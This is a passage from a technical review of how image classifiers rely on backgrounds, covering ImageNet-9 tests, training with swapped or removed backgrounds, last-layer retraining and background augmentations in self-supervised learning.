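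Models trained on images with captions seem to rely more on backgrounds, though captions may have little to do with it. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that its new model scores 91.01% on Mixed-Same and 79.75% on Mixed-Rand, a BG-Gap of 11.26 points. Two comparison models, trained with the established InfoNCE and SigLIP methods, have gaps of 12.10 and 11.06 points. The paper describes the new model as the least affected by background changes, which is true when the drop in accuracy is measured from the original photographs. The SigLIP model has a slightly smaller BG-Gap, but all three models are close on that measure.

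These gaps are about twice those of DINOv2, but the tests differ. *LeVLJEPA* trained a nine-class classifier on top of each frozen model, using the original IN-9 photographs, where backgrounds correlate with labels. In 2020, the networks with large gaps were also those trained on only the nine classes. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the classifier rather than the frozen model.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) is the widest survey of current models, covering 35 of them and keeping ImageNet's 1,000 labels. When the object was removed and the hole filled in under human supervision, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, where chance is 0.1%. None of the six had trained on empty backgrounds. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained normally scored 3.8% on images with the object blacked out. The comparison is loose because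 the pictures and the way of filling the hole were different, but it suggests that using black rectangles underestimates how much normal classifiers know about backgrounds.

About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, nearly nine times as many as expected by chance. The 2020 result also seems to persist, since the ConvNeXt family was among the highest scorers on bare backgrounds, and one of its members, ConvNeXt-L, had been the most robust network in Piekarek and Szyc's tests.

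When Bersch and colleagues cut out objects and placed them on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points. This drop is a rough estimate of how much natural backgrounds add to a current classifier's accuracy, although it includes any loss caused by cutting out the objects.

Their main experiment varied how well objects matched their backgrounds. Each classifier stores a list of numbers for every class, and they treated classes with similar lists as similar. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from images of other classes, ranging from very similar to unrelated, in 953,862 combinations. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models as the classes became less similar, with a total drop of 9 to 19 points. CLIP showed the same pattern, so learning from captions doesn't remove the effect. The images were pasted at every level of similarity, so pasting alone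 can't explain the drop. After they adjusted for the size and position of objects and for the difficulty of individual cutouts and scenes, the average drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points.

The steady decline depends on that measure of similarity. With distances taken from WordNet, accuracy fell and then rose. The decline is also an average over scenes, and for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy went up as the object became less related to the scene. These backgrounds were more often human surroundings than natural ones, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

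The abstract backgrounds in ImageNet-BG, such as textures, help show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a competing scene. In Piekarek and Szyc's tests, ConvNeXt-L lost 5.3 points of accuracy on abstract backgrounds and 9.5 on real ones, so the real scene accounted for about 4 points of the drop. The difference was 6.6 points for a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) and 9.4 for the small MobileNet V3.

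Their averages hide large differences between classes. Over all 13 models, accuracy on "basketball" fell from 96.4% to 21.9% on real backgrounds, presumably because photographs of basketballs tend to show players and a court. Accuracy on "loudspeaker" rose from 62.2% to 80.1%, so the original backgrounds had been lowering it, perhaps because they contained other things that a classifier could name.

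### Fault or legitimate evidence

Researchers disagree about whether relying on backgrounds is a defect. Xiao and colleagues, citing Antonio Torralba's work on human vision, acknowledge that people also use context, especially when an object is blurred. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that spurious features are not always harmful, citing earlier findings that removing them can lower accuracy and can hurt some groups more than others.

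Xiao and colleagues point out that people can clearly recognise most objects in ImageNet. Classifiers should therefore rarely need the background to make up for a blurred object, yet they fail when it changes, so they seem to rely on it more than people do. This inference rests on how clear the pictures are rather than on a comparison with human scores on Mixed-Rand. An older experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports it, because their network beat people by a wide margin on backgrounds alone but lost to them on objects. Xiao and colleagues also report that more accurate models were more robust to background changes, which suggests that ignoring the background need not reduce accuracy.

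The two sides disagree partly because they have different pictures in mind. Suppose a pasture makes a cow nine times as likely as a camel, and that background and shape are independent clues once the animal is given. If the animal is clearly visible and its shape favours "camel" by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 100 to 9 for "camel". If the animal is a blur that favours "camel" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 2 for "cow", so "cow" is the better guess. A classifier that weighed evidence this way would use the background in every picture, but swapping the background would change its answer only where the object was unclear. Using context becomes a problem when it outweighs a clear object, or when the background odds come from a training set that doesn't resemble the place where the classifier will work.

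There is evidence that classifiers can misclassify objects they have detected. Bersch and colleagues examined one vision transformer and found errors in which many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. In 98.7% of these cases, the right label was still among the network's top five. A rule that compared the top two candidates and favored the one whose supporting patches were close together raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to tune it. These errors are hard to defend as a sensible use of context. But most of the extra errors on badly matched backgrounds came from images where few patches had detected the object.

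Removing the background can also lower accuracy on some images. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) edited the background cue out of Waterbirds test images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. That trade is probably worth making for counting birds at unfamiliar sites, though someone sorting holiday photos might reasonably refuse it.

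Aniraj and colleagues argue that context helps to find an object but should not influence how it is classified. In their system, one network looks at the whole picture and marks the relevant patches, and another network receives only those patches. The background has to be removed before the second network starts because information from it spreads through a network during processing. Wang and Lu found that, a little past the halfway point in a typical network, resetting the part that corresponds to the background no longer undoes its influence.

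With the background blocked at the start of the second network, the BG-Gap fell to 2.4 points and accuracy on Mixed-Rand reached 91.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 97.5%, against 98.1% for a DINOv2 of the same size given the whole image. The marked patches may still include slivers of scenery, and their outline reveals the object's shape. Even so, the loss of only 0.6 points suggests that far fewer than a third of these photographs need their backgrounds to be recognised. The 35% measured how much one network had come to depend on backgrounds.

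## Training on random backgrounds in ImageNet-9

If a network relies on backgrounds because they predict the labels in its training images, training it on random backgrounds should remove that reliance. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training a separate ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and testing each network on every version. Training on Mixed-Rand, the version with random backgrounds, removed nearly all of the reliance, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 12.7 points. Most of that loss seems to come from cutting objects out and pasting them onto new backgrounds, and later methods avoided much of it.

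### What random backgrounds change

The three copies below differ only in their training images.

| Tested on | Trained on Original | Trained on Mixed-Same | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Only-FG | 63.2% | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| Only-BG-T | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

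Training on Mixed-Rand instead of Original reduces the BG-Gap from 20.2 points to −0.2. This is mostly because accuracy on random backgrounds rises by 18.0 points, while accuracy on same-class backgrounds falls by 2.5. (In their text, Xiao and colleagues put the rise at 17.3 points, which doesn't match the accuracies they list.) Even on Mixed-Next, where the backgrounds are consistently misleading, this network loses almost no accuracy.

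Between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, the network trained on Mixed-Rand loses only 1.7 points, compared with 32.4 for the network trained on originals.

The gains from training on random backgrounds almost certainly come from breaking the link between background and label, not from exposure to the cut edges that appear in both the training and the test images. The network trained on Mixed-Same was also trained on pasted images, yet it does slightly worse than the network trained on originals, both on random backgrounds and on objects against black. Its BG-Gap is 23.0 points, the largest of the three networks.

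Perhaps the most encouraging result is the rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 74.9% on Only-FG, where objects appear on a black background. That background gives no clues about the object, so the network seems to have become better at recognising objects as well as worse at using backgrounds.

Removing the backgrounds from training images doesn't have the same effect as randomizing them. The network trained on Only-FG, whose images have no backgrounds to ignore, scores 84.2% on objects against black but only 54.6% on ordinary photographs. It also did badly on both same-class and random backgrounds.

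Training on more photographs can raise accuracy as much as training on random backgrounds. The network trained on the larger, unedited IN-9L relies on backgrounds far more than the network trained on Mixed-Rand, but it recognises objects so much better that it classifies at least as many images correctly on both Mixed-Rand (75.6%) and Mixed-Next (71.2%). When both options are available, collecting more photographs is probably better than swapping the backgrounds of existing ones.

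Researchers still use Mixed-Rand training to control how much networks depend on backgrounds. Lei You created 48 of the 72 models in the 2026 audit by fine-tuning six network designs on original, random-background, next-class-background and object-only images, so that the models would differ in how much they used backgrounds and in which direction.

### Splitting the 12.7 points

Mixed-Rand training images differ from the originals in two ways: their objects have been through cutting and pasting, and their backgrounds no longer match the class. Mixed-Same images differ only in the first way. Xiao and colleagues don't use this to divide up the loss, but their published accuracies on original photographs allow it:

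Total loss: 85.95 − 73.23 = 12.72 points

Loss that comes with pasting: 85.95 − 75.01 = 10.94 points

Further loss from randomising the background's class: 75.01 − 73.23 = 1.78 points

By this calculation, pasting accounts for about six-sevenths of the loss. The split is nearly the same on the IN-9L test images, which include photographs without bounding boxes. There, pasting accounts for 11.2 points and randomising for 1.7.

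The 1.8-point loss from randomising is too imprecise to rely on. The accuracies are reported without a measure of spread. If only one of two networks were right on 20% of the 4,050 test images, the random choice of images would give the difference in their accuracy a standard error of √(0.20/4,050), or about 0.7 points. Training the same network again also changes its accuracy. In a similar experiment with three runs, accuracy on the original images had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The true loss could therefore be close to zero or twice as large as 1.8 points, but the 10.9-point difference is well outside that range.

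The 1.8-point difference also doesn't measure how much the background helps, because it combines two effects that nearly cancel. The Mixed-Rand network has lost the background as a source of evidence but uses the object better. Compared with the Mixed-Same network, it is 27.0 points less accurate on bare backgrounds and 13.2 points more accurate on bare objects. On Mixed-Same test images, where the background still helps and both networks were trained on pasted images, it is 3.1 points less accurate.

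"Pasting" also includes the effects of faulty cutouts that nobody removed from the training images and of repeated strips in the backgrounds. Even when the new background comes from the same class as the object, the two may no longer match in ways such as the direction of the light and the scale of nearby things.

Networks trained on pasted images seem to lose accuracy on ordinary photographs more because the training images are poor than because the two kinds of image differ. The Mixed-Same network scores 74.4% on its own kind of image and 75.0% on originals, and the Mixed-Rand network scores 71.5% and 73.2%. Pasted test images may be harder to classify, which could hide some effect of the difference. If poor training images are the main cause, better masks and cleaner backgrounds might recover much of the lost accuracy.

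### Adding altered images to the originals

Xiao and colleagues replaced the original photographs, whereas Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, kept them and added two kinds of altered copies. Factual images keep the object and its label but change the background, which teaches the network that a dog away from its lawn is still a dog. To teach it that the lawn alone is not a dog, counterfactual images keep the background, remove the object and are labeled "not this class".

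The training loss has one term for each kind of image:

loss = −log p(original) − log p(factual) − log(1 − p(counterfactual))

Here p is the probability the network gives to the photograph's true label. Suppose the network is given a photograph of a lawn from which the dog has been removed. If it still gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the last term is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, the term is about 0.1. The term doesn't include a label for what the picture does show.

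Chang and colleagues tried two other ways of training on the empty scenes. Training the classifier to give every class equal probability did little to remove spurious correlations. Leaving out the removed object's class and giving the others equal probability worked better, but less well than the formula above.

For the factual images, they used the object outlines that come with ImageNet-9. For the counterfactual ones, they removed the whole bounding box, because a dog-shaped hole would still reveal that the image had shown a dog. They compared several ways of filling the altered region. "Random" fills it with noise. "Shuffle" rearranges its pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the shapes. "Tile" repeats a strip of background, much as Xiao and colleagues did. They also tried a generative model, pretrained on ImageNet, that fills the region with plausible content. For factual images,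 they also tried adversarial noise, computed to mislead the network and added only to the background.

The table gives averages over three runs with a variant of ResNet-50.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.0% | 71.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| + factual, Shuffle | 83.5% | 73.8% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| + factual, Random | 83.2% | 73.9% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
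| + factual, adversarial noise | 82.6% | 70.6% | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| + counterfactual, Tile | 81.9% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| + counterfactual, generative model | 80.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| + factual Shuffle and counterfactual generative model | 81.2% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 54.2% |

Factual Shuffle improved accuracy on all four test sets, including the original images. This surprised Chang and colleagues, who had expected a network that relied less on backgrounds to do worse on images where the background helps. They suggest that the extra images gave the network more training on objects. Accuracy rose only 1.5 points on the original images, but it rose 5.6 points on Mixed-Rand, which is several times the variation between runs.

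Another of their measurements supports that explanation. They compared each network's predictions on Mixed-Next and on the original photographs, and recorded how much the misleading background raised the probability of its own class. The rise was 10.1 percentage points with standard training and only slightly less, 9.2, with factual Shuffle, perhaps because scrambling a background keeps its colors, such as the green of grass. Training on counterfactual images from the generative model reduced the rise to 7.4 points, even though that network was less accurate than the Shuffle one on all four test sets.

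Counterfactual Tile barely changed accuracy on the originals but lowered it on every mixed set, by 12.2 points on Mixed-Same, 5.0 on Mixed-Rand and 1.6 on Mixed-Next. Chang and colleagues say only that counterfactual images work best when the filling looks natural, but the order of the losses suggests a more specific cause. In training, repeated strips appeared only in pictures labelled "not this class", so the network could learn that strips rule out whatever class the scene suggests. The mixed test images also have strips in their backgrounds. Ruling out that class would do the most harm on Mixed-Same, where it is the correct one.

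The network trained with Tile has the smallest BG-Gap in the table, at 12.3 points, even though Tile lowered accuracy the most. The much more accurate Shuffle network has a gap of 16.7 points.

Chang and colleagues also compared training on their images with a method that adds a penalty to the loss whenever pixels outside the object influence the score. A mild penalty raised accuracy on Mixed-Next by a point, to 48.5%. A strong penalty lowered it to 45.9%, even though heat maps of the influential pixels matched the objects about as well as they did for the Shuffle network, which scored 53.3%. A heat map centred on the object is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises it. This also applies to the two pairs of heat maps that Xiao and colleagues use to illustrate the effect of Mixed-Rand training.

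### Training on originals and random backgrounds together

Chang and colleagues used a real background swap on camera-trap photographs, giving each object a tiled background from an image of another class. They left it out of the ImageNet-9 comparison because the Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next test images are made the same way, which would have given it an unfair advantage.

The concern is reasonable, though results from the network trained on Mixed-Same suggest that familiarity with pasted images helps little without random backgrounds. The omission also hides a large difference. On Mixed-Rand, the best combination in their table improves on standard training by 6.7 points, while training with Xiao and colleagues' random backgrounds gave an improvement of 18.0 points from a similar starting level.

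Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, made the missing comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 on originals, on Mixed-Rand images, and on both together. They also tried pairing each original with its swapped version and penalising the network for treating the two differently:

loss = ½ × original loss + ½ × swapped loss + λ × (√original loss − √swapped loss)²

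The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is 0.04 on a dog in its garden and 1.00 on the same dog in front of a reef, the average loss is 0.52 and the penalty, before multiplying by λ, is (√0.04 − √1.00)² = 0.64. If both losses were 0.52, the average would be the same but the penalty would be zero. The network can no longer make up for a poor answer on the reef with a very good one in the garden. A second variant penalizes differences between the probabilities the network gives to all the classes.

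| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Only-FG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 69.4% | 59.6% | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Mixed-Rand | 49.4% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Both | 64.0% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Both, with losses matched | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Both, with probabilities matched | 70.8% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 67.5% |

Training on Mixed-Rand alone lowered accuracy on the original images by 20.0 points, a larger drop than in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Adding the originals back to the training set reduced the drop to 5.4 points and also improved accuracy on random backgrounds. When the pairs were matched, both variants were more accurate on the originals than standard training. Training on random backgrounds therefore does not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

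Standard training reached only 69.4% here, compared with 82.0% for Chang and colleagues and 86.0% for Xiao and colleagues on the same photographs with similar networks. Even the best network in this table is well below those baselines. Matching the pairs may partly compensate for a weak training recipe, and the experiment doesn't show that it would improve a network already at 86%. Processing two images for every update also doubles the computation.

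### Retraining only the last layer

In the experiments so far, the whole network was trained on the altered images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined how much of the network needs this training. In a ResNet-50, everything before the last layer turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If some features respond to dogs and others to lawns, smaller weights on the lawn features are enough to stop the lawn from affecting the answer.

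In one experiment, researchers froze the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained three new last layers for the nine classes. One was trained on original photographs, one on Mixed-Rand images, and one on equal numbers of both. The first served as the baseline because the model's original last layer predicts ImageNet's classes instead of these nine.

The baseline scored about 92% on Only-FG, which shows objects against black, and 86% on Mixed-Rand. A network that had learned only scenery would fail on Only-FG, so the features must already have described the objects well, and the new backgrounds were interfering. Retraining the last layer on either set with Mixed-Rand images improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand, on Only-FG, and on objects that Kirichenko and colleagues had pasted onto paintings, although none of the last layers had trained on painting backgrounds. Accuracy on the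 original images dropped slightly, and less when the training set included them. A vision transformer gave similar results.

Each test object also appeared on seven new backgrounds: one from another ImageNet-9 image, one painting and five plain colours. The baseline's prediction matched its prediction on the original photograph 87.5% of the time. Retraining raised this to 92.4% with Mixed-Rand images alone and 93.1% with both kinds.

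Another count by Kirichenko and colleagues probably understates the improvement. They report that the model's answer on Mixed-Rand matched the background's class and not the object's in 14.8% of images for the baseline, 11.2% after retraining on Mixed-Rand and 11.7% after retraining on both. But the baseline gets only about 14% of these images wrong, so the 14.8% must include some correct answers. These probably come from the roughly one in nine images whose random background happens to be from the object's own class. If those images contribute between 10 and 11 points to each figure, errors that match the background's class fell from about 4% of images to about 1%.

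The baseline scored 86% with a nine-class last layer and no random backgrounds in its training. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with its original 1,000 labels had scored 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The difference fits the suspicion that labels such as "seashore" had lowered the ImageNet networks' scores. The baseline's score is also well above the 71.5% that Xiao and colleagues got by training a whole network on Mixed-Rand, so on this test, features learned from all of ImageNet helped more than random backgrounds on about 45,000 images.

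Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that standard training often learns features of the object, but that the last layer then gives too much weight to the background. The evidence for this is good for ImageNet features, but a network trained only on the 45,405 original images of ImageNet-9 may not have equally good features. Such a network scored 63.2% on Only-FG, 11.7 points less than one trained on Mixed-Rand, and nobody in these studies tested whether retraining the last layer would close that gap. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that last-layer retraining depends on standard training having learned both object and background features.

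In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied retraining only the last layer, using medical images and other data. They found that it can raise accuracy in the worst group but still leave the classifier vulnerable to spurious correlations.

A possible reason is that many features respond to both the object and its surroundings. If a feature's value rises for both fur and grass, no weight on that feature can keep one response and remove the other. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on images that place a handwritten digit next to a photograph of an object. The object determines the label, and the digit correlates with it. They replaced each half in turn and calculated the object half's share of the total change in the network's output. The share was 69.9% after standard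 training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data in which the digit did not help predict the label.

Chew and Wang trace the mixing to a step just before the last layer, where the network averages each feature over the whole picture. Before this step, most individual positions respond to either the object or the digit. They replaced the plain average with a small trainable module that gives some positions more weight than others, and retrained it together with the last layer on balanced data. The object's share rose to 95.2%. They did not try this on ImageNet-9, where the object and background may be harder to separate by position because the background surrounds the object instead of sitting beside it.

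## Background swaps in training without labels

In a labelled training set, random backgrounds help by breaking the link between background and label. Many current networks, however, learn mostly from unlabelled photographs, an approach called self-supervised learning. The background can still be a shortcut here, because the usual task is to recognise that two views come from the same photograph.

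### Why matching views rewards the background

The best-known form of this training is contrastive learning. A program makes two altered copies, called views, of each photograph by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of the two views together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other photographs.

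One of the two views is the query, the other is the positive, and views of other photographs are the negatives. The loss for one query is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and the positive, s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a negative, and the sum runs over all negatives. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the positive is much more similar to the query than any negative. MoCo-v2, a widely used contrastive method, compares each query with 65,536 negatives.

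After training without labels, researchers usually freeze the network and train a single layer on top of it with labels. The accuracy of that layer shows how useful the network's features are.

When a network learns without labels by matching two crops of the same photograph, nothing in the loss favours the object over the background. Two crops of a dog on a lawn usually both show the lawn, and few other photographs show the same lawn, so the network can match the crops by the grass alone. Grass usually identifies the photograph a crop came from, but in labelled training it is an unreliable clue to "dog" because some dogs are indoors.

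Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, looked for reliance on backgrounds in three contrastive models. For images that the models got wrong, they retrieved the images with the most similar embeddings. In many cases these shared the original's background but not its object, whereas a supervised network retrieved images with similar objects. They suggest that labels discourage reliance on backgrounds, because grass and sky appear in many classes while a given object appears in only one. They give examples but no count, so their evidence doesn't show how common the problem is.

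### Removal, random replacement and swaps

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tested three ways of discouraging the shortcut:

- BG_RM removes the background and puts plain grey of a random brightness in its place.
- BG_Random replaces it with a tiled background from another photograph, made much as Xiao and colleagues made theirs.
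- BG_Swaps gives the query and the positive random backgrounds in the same way, and adds a negative that has the query's own background.

They made the masks with a detector they had trained without human annotation, since one trained on labels would have made the method depend on labels.

The formula for the extra negative is

matched negative = m × r + (1 − m) × q

where q is the query, m is the query's mask and r is a random image. Suppose the query is a dog pasted onto a reef, the positive is another crop of the same dog pasted onto a road, and r is a photograph of a truck. The negative is then the same reef, with a dog-shaped piece of the truck photograph where the dog was.

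In an invented example, one network encodes only backgrounds and another only objects. Each gives two images a similarity of 0.9 when the part it encodes matches and 0.1 when it doesn't. With a single negative and τ = 0.2, each step changes the loss as follows.

| Invented training images | Background network | Object network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views, ordinary negative | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random backgrounds, ordinary negative | 0.69 | 0.02 |
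| Random backgrounds, matched negative | 4.02 | 0.02 |

Contrastive training on ordinary views doesn't favor a network that matches images by subject over one that matches them by background. With random backgrounds, the network that relies on backgrounds does no better than chance at telling the positive from the negative. With a negative that has the same background as the query, it rates the negative as much more similar to the query than the positive is. This happens, for example, when the query and the negative both show a reef and the positive shows a road.

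In the real method for MoCo-v2, Ryali and colleagues replaced the query's background, replaced the positive's background, and included a matched negative, each with probability 0.2. If the three choices are independent, about half of all queries involve at least one change, and fewer than one in a hundred involve all three.

Training with the swaps doesn't seem to teach a network to ignore shape, though it could in principle, because the matched negative also keeps the dog's outline. On test images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, MoCo-v2 followed the shape in 28.8% of its decisions without the swaps and 33.4% with them.

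### Results with three methods

Ryali and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV. BYOL uses no negatives, and trains one network to predict the embedding that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to another view of the same image. SwAV sorts views into clusters and predicts one view's cluster from the other. BG_Swaps needs negatives, so it applies only to MoCo-v2.

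| Training | ImageNet | Only-FG | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.4% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.7% | 74.4% | 81.8% | 70.7% | 11.1 points |
| MoCo-v2 + BG_RM | 69.1% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 76.3% | 7.7 points |
| MoCo-v2 + BG_Swaps | 69.5% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 84.1% | 3.8 points |
| BYOL | 72.7% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 79.6% | 6.6 points |
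| BYOL + BG_Random | 73.9% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 85.5% | 4.6 points |
| SwAV | 72.2% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 71.3% | 10.9 points |
| SwAV + BG_Random | 73.4% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 77.0% | 9.3 points |

When trained without background changes, MoCo-v2 and SwAV have larger gaps than the supervised network, as expected from the argument about shared backgrounds. BYOL's gap is not larger, at least after 300 passes through the data. After 1,000 passes its gap was 9.1 points, so longer training on ordinary views does not reliably eliminate the gap.

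With BG_Swaps, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose by 6.1 points on Mixed-Same and by 13.4 on Mixed-Rand, so the gap between them shrank without a loss on either. This network beat the supervised one by 5.2 points on random backgrounds, although it was 6.9 points behind on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Some of the accuracy gain on the mixed sets may come from familiarity, since the training and test images both contain pasted objects and tiled backgrounds. Familiarity can't explain the gain on ordinary photographs, which was 1.8 points with a standard error of about 0.1. It also doesn't easily explain the results on Only-FG, where objects appear on black. BG_RM images look more like Only-FG images than BG_Swaps images do, yet training with BG_Swaps raised Only-FG accuracy more, so the network seems to have learned objects better.

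This network's accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 photographs rose from 92.7% to 94.2%, whereas Xiao and colleagues' supervised network lost accuracy on them. This is probably in part because only a small share of the views were altered. When Ryali and colleagues used BG_Random on half of the views, MoCo-v2 scored 66.8% on ImageNet, compared with 67.7% without background changes.

SwAV's accuracy improved, but most of its gap remained, and its score on backgrounds alone (Only-BG-T) rose from 15.8% to 17.6%. This may be because SwAV also trains on six small crops of each photograph, whose backgrounds Ryali and colleagues did not change. A small crop may show only grass, but the network still has to predict the whole photograph's cluster from it.

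The gains were larger when labels were scarce. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 photographs per class, a last layer on top of the frozen MoCo-v2 network scored 52.0% without background changes, 54.1% with BG_RM and 56.0% with BG_Swaps. With 10% of the labels, BG_Swaps added 2.0 points. The gains were probably larger with fewer labels because a layer trained on so few examples can easily learn coincidental patterns. If 9 of 13 photographs of a dog breed happen to show snow, the layer can learn to identify the breed by snow unless its input features mostly describe dogs.

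Changing backgrounds during training lowers accuracy when the task is to recognise the background itself. On Places-205, a set of photographs labelled by type of scene, BG_Swaps lowered MoCo-v2's accuracy from 28.7% to 25.8%, and BG_Random lowered BYOL's from 44.5% to 42.1%. Ryali and colleagues expected this, and suggest training a network with two outputs, only one of which learns to ignore backgrounds.

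### What each component adds

Ryali and colleagues added the components of BG_Swaps to MoCo-v2 one at a time to find out which part matters. They used masks from U²-Net, a detector trained on human annotations, so the last figure is slightly higher than the 69.5% above.

| Background changes | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Random background in the query | 68.3% |
| Random background in the positive | 68.2% |
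| Random backgrounds in both | 69.1% |
| Random backgrounds in both, plus a matched negative | 69.7% |

The two random backgrounds add 0.6 and 0.5 points separately and 1.4 together. The matched negative adds another 0.6 points. One matched negative is enough, since using five in a related experiment gave 68.9% instead of 68.8%.

The full version of BG_RM reached 69.3% with the same masks, although it looks like the weakest of the three ideas because grey backgrounds never occur in the photographs the classifier will later see. A control experiment suggests why accuracy rose. When Ryali and colleagues used grey backgrounds only in the query, accuracy was 67.8%, practically the same as with no change. In the full version the positives are sometimes grey too, and MoCo-v2 stores its positives and reuses them as negatives for later queries. A grey query is then compared with grey negatives, so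 BG_RM accidentally produces a rough kind of matched negative.

Ryali and colleagues suggest that random cropping may already start to teach a network to ignore backgrounds. When they replaced the random crops in MoCo-v2 with a fixed central crop, accuracy fell to 26.8%, and adding BG_Swaps raised it to 49.6%.

### Why it might help only here

Ryali and colleagues found no such gain in ordinary accuracy from background changes in supervised training. They also tried RotNet, a self-supervised method that doesn't compare images but trains a network to tell how a photograph has been rotated. Without background changes, the learned features gave 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With BG_Random, accuracy was between 35.7% and 36.1%, depending on how often they used it, and with BG_RM it was between 34.8% and 36.0%.

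They conclude from these two failures that neither separating objects from their usual backgrounds nor making backgrounds less useful is enough. They speculate that the changes help most when training compares images for similarity, because a network can then use the background as a shortcut to place two images close together or far apart, and so learn less about their content.

This is a conjecture, though the results with MoCo-v2 fit it well. BYOL and SwAV also improved, and they don't use negatives, which narrows the possible explanations. All three successful methods match two views of one photograph.

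The RotNet results are weaker support than they seem. Ryali and colleagues changed the background before rotating the image, so a random new background rotated with the object, and its sky still showed which way was up. Only BG_RM removed that clue. The RotNet experiments also used AlexNet instead of ResNet-50, so they differed from the other experiments in more than the training task.

The supervised result concerns accuracy on ordinary photographs, where a supervised network had little to gain. Training on random backgrounds can still make a supervised network much less dependent on backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues' experiments had already shown.

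### The earlier method, DiLo

A year earlier, Zhao and colleagues had introduced DiLo, a contrastive training method that pastes objects onto new backgrounds. They used grey backgrounds, textures, and pieces of ImageNet photographs without a prominent object. With the first version of MoCo, grey backgrounds raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.6% to 62.8%, pieces of photographs raised it to 62.1%, and textures had no effect. Replacing the background in every view instead of only some lowered accuracy by 13.0 points.

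DiLo improved MoCo-v2 less, raising its accuracy from 67.5% to 67.9%. Ryali and colleagues describe their own gains as seven times (BG_RM) and nine times (BG_Swaps) as large, but they measure DiLo against their own MoCo-v2 baseline of 67.7%, which reduces its gain to 0.2 points. Against Zhao and colleagues' baseline of 67.5%, DiLo gains 0.4 points, and the gain from BG_Swaps is between four and five times as large.

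The masks seem to explain much of the remaining difference. The 67.9% came from using masks made by a hand-designed method of finding objects. With masks from a network trained on about 10,000 annotated images, DiLo reached 69.2%, almost the same as the 69.3% that BG_RM reached with annotated masks. The clearest advances in the later work are good masks without annotation and the matched negative.

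### Current self-supervised models

Ryali and colleagues left vision transformers to future work, and the leading self-supervised models, such as DINOv2, are now of this type. They are still trained by matching two views of one photograph. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO-style models, changing one component at a time, and tested whether the features could match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the beaks of two birds. Training with just two large crops of the same image gave a score of 31.2, which fell to 7.3 when the two crops came from different images of the same class.

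Sunagad and colleagues' result is relevant to reducing reliance on backgrounds, although they didn't measure that reliance. Pairing different photographs would also stop the two views from sharing a background, but it ruins the features. A background swap keeps the same individual object in both views and changes only what surrounds it.

DINOv2 still appears to rely on backgrounds. Aniraj and colleagues measured a BG-Gap of 6.0 points for its medium version, which is larger than the 4.6 points of a supervised transformer of the same size and the 3.8 points of the 2021 ResNet-50 trained with BG_Swaps. The ResNet-50 also came within 3 points of DINOv2 on Mixed-Rand, although DINOv2 is far more accurate on ordinary photographs.

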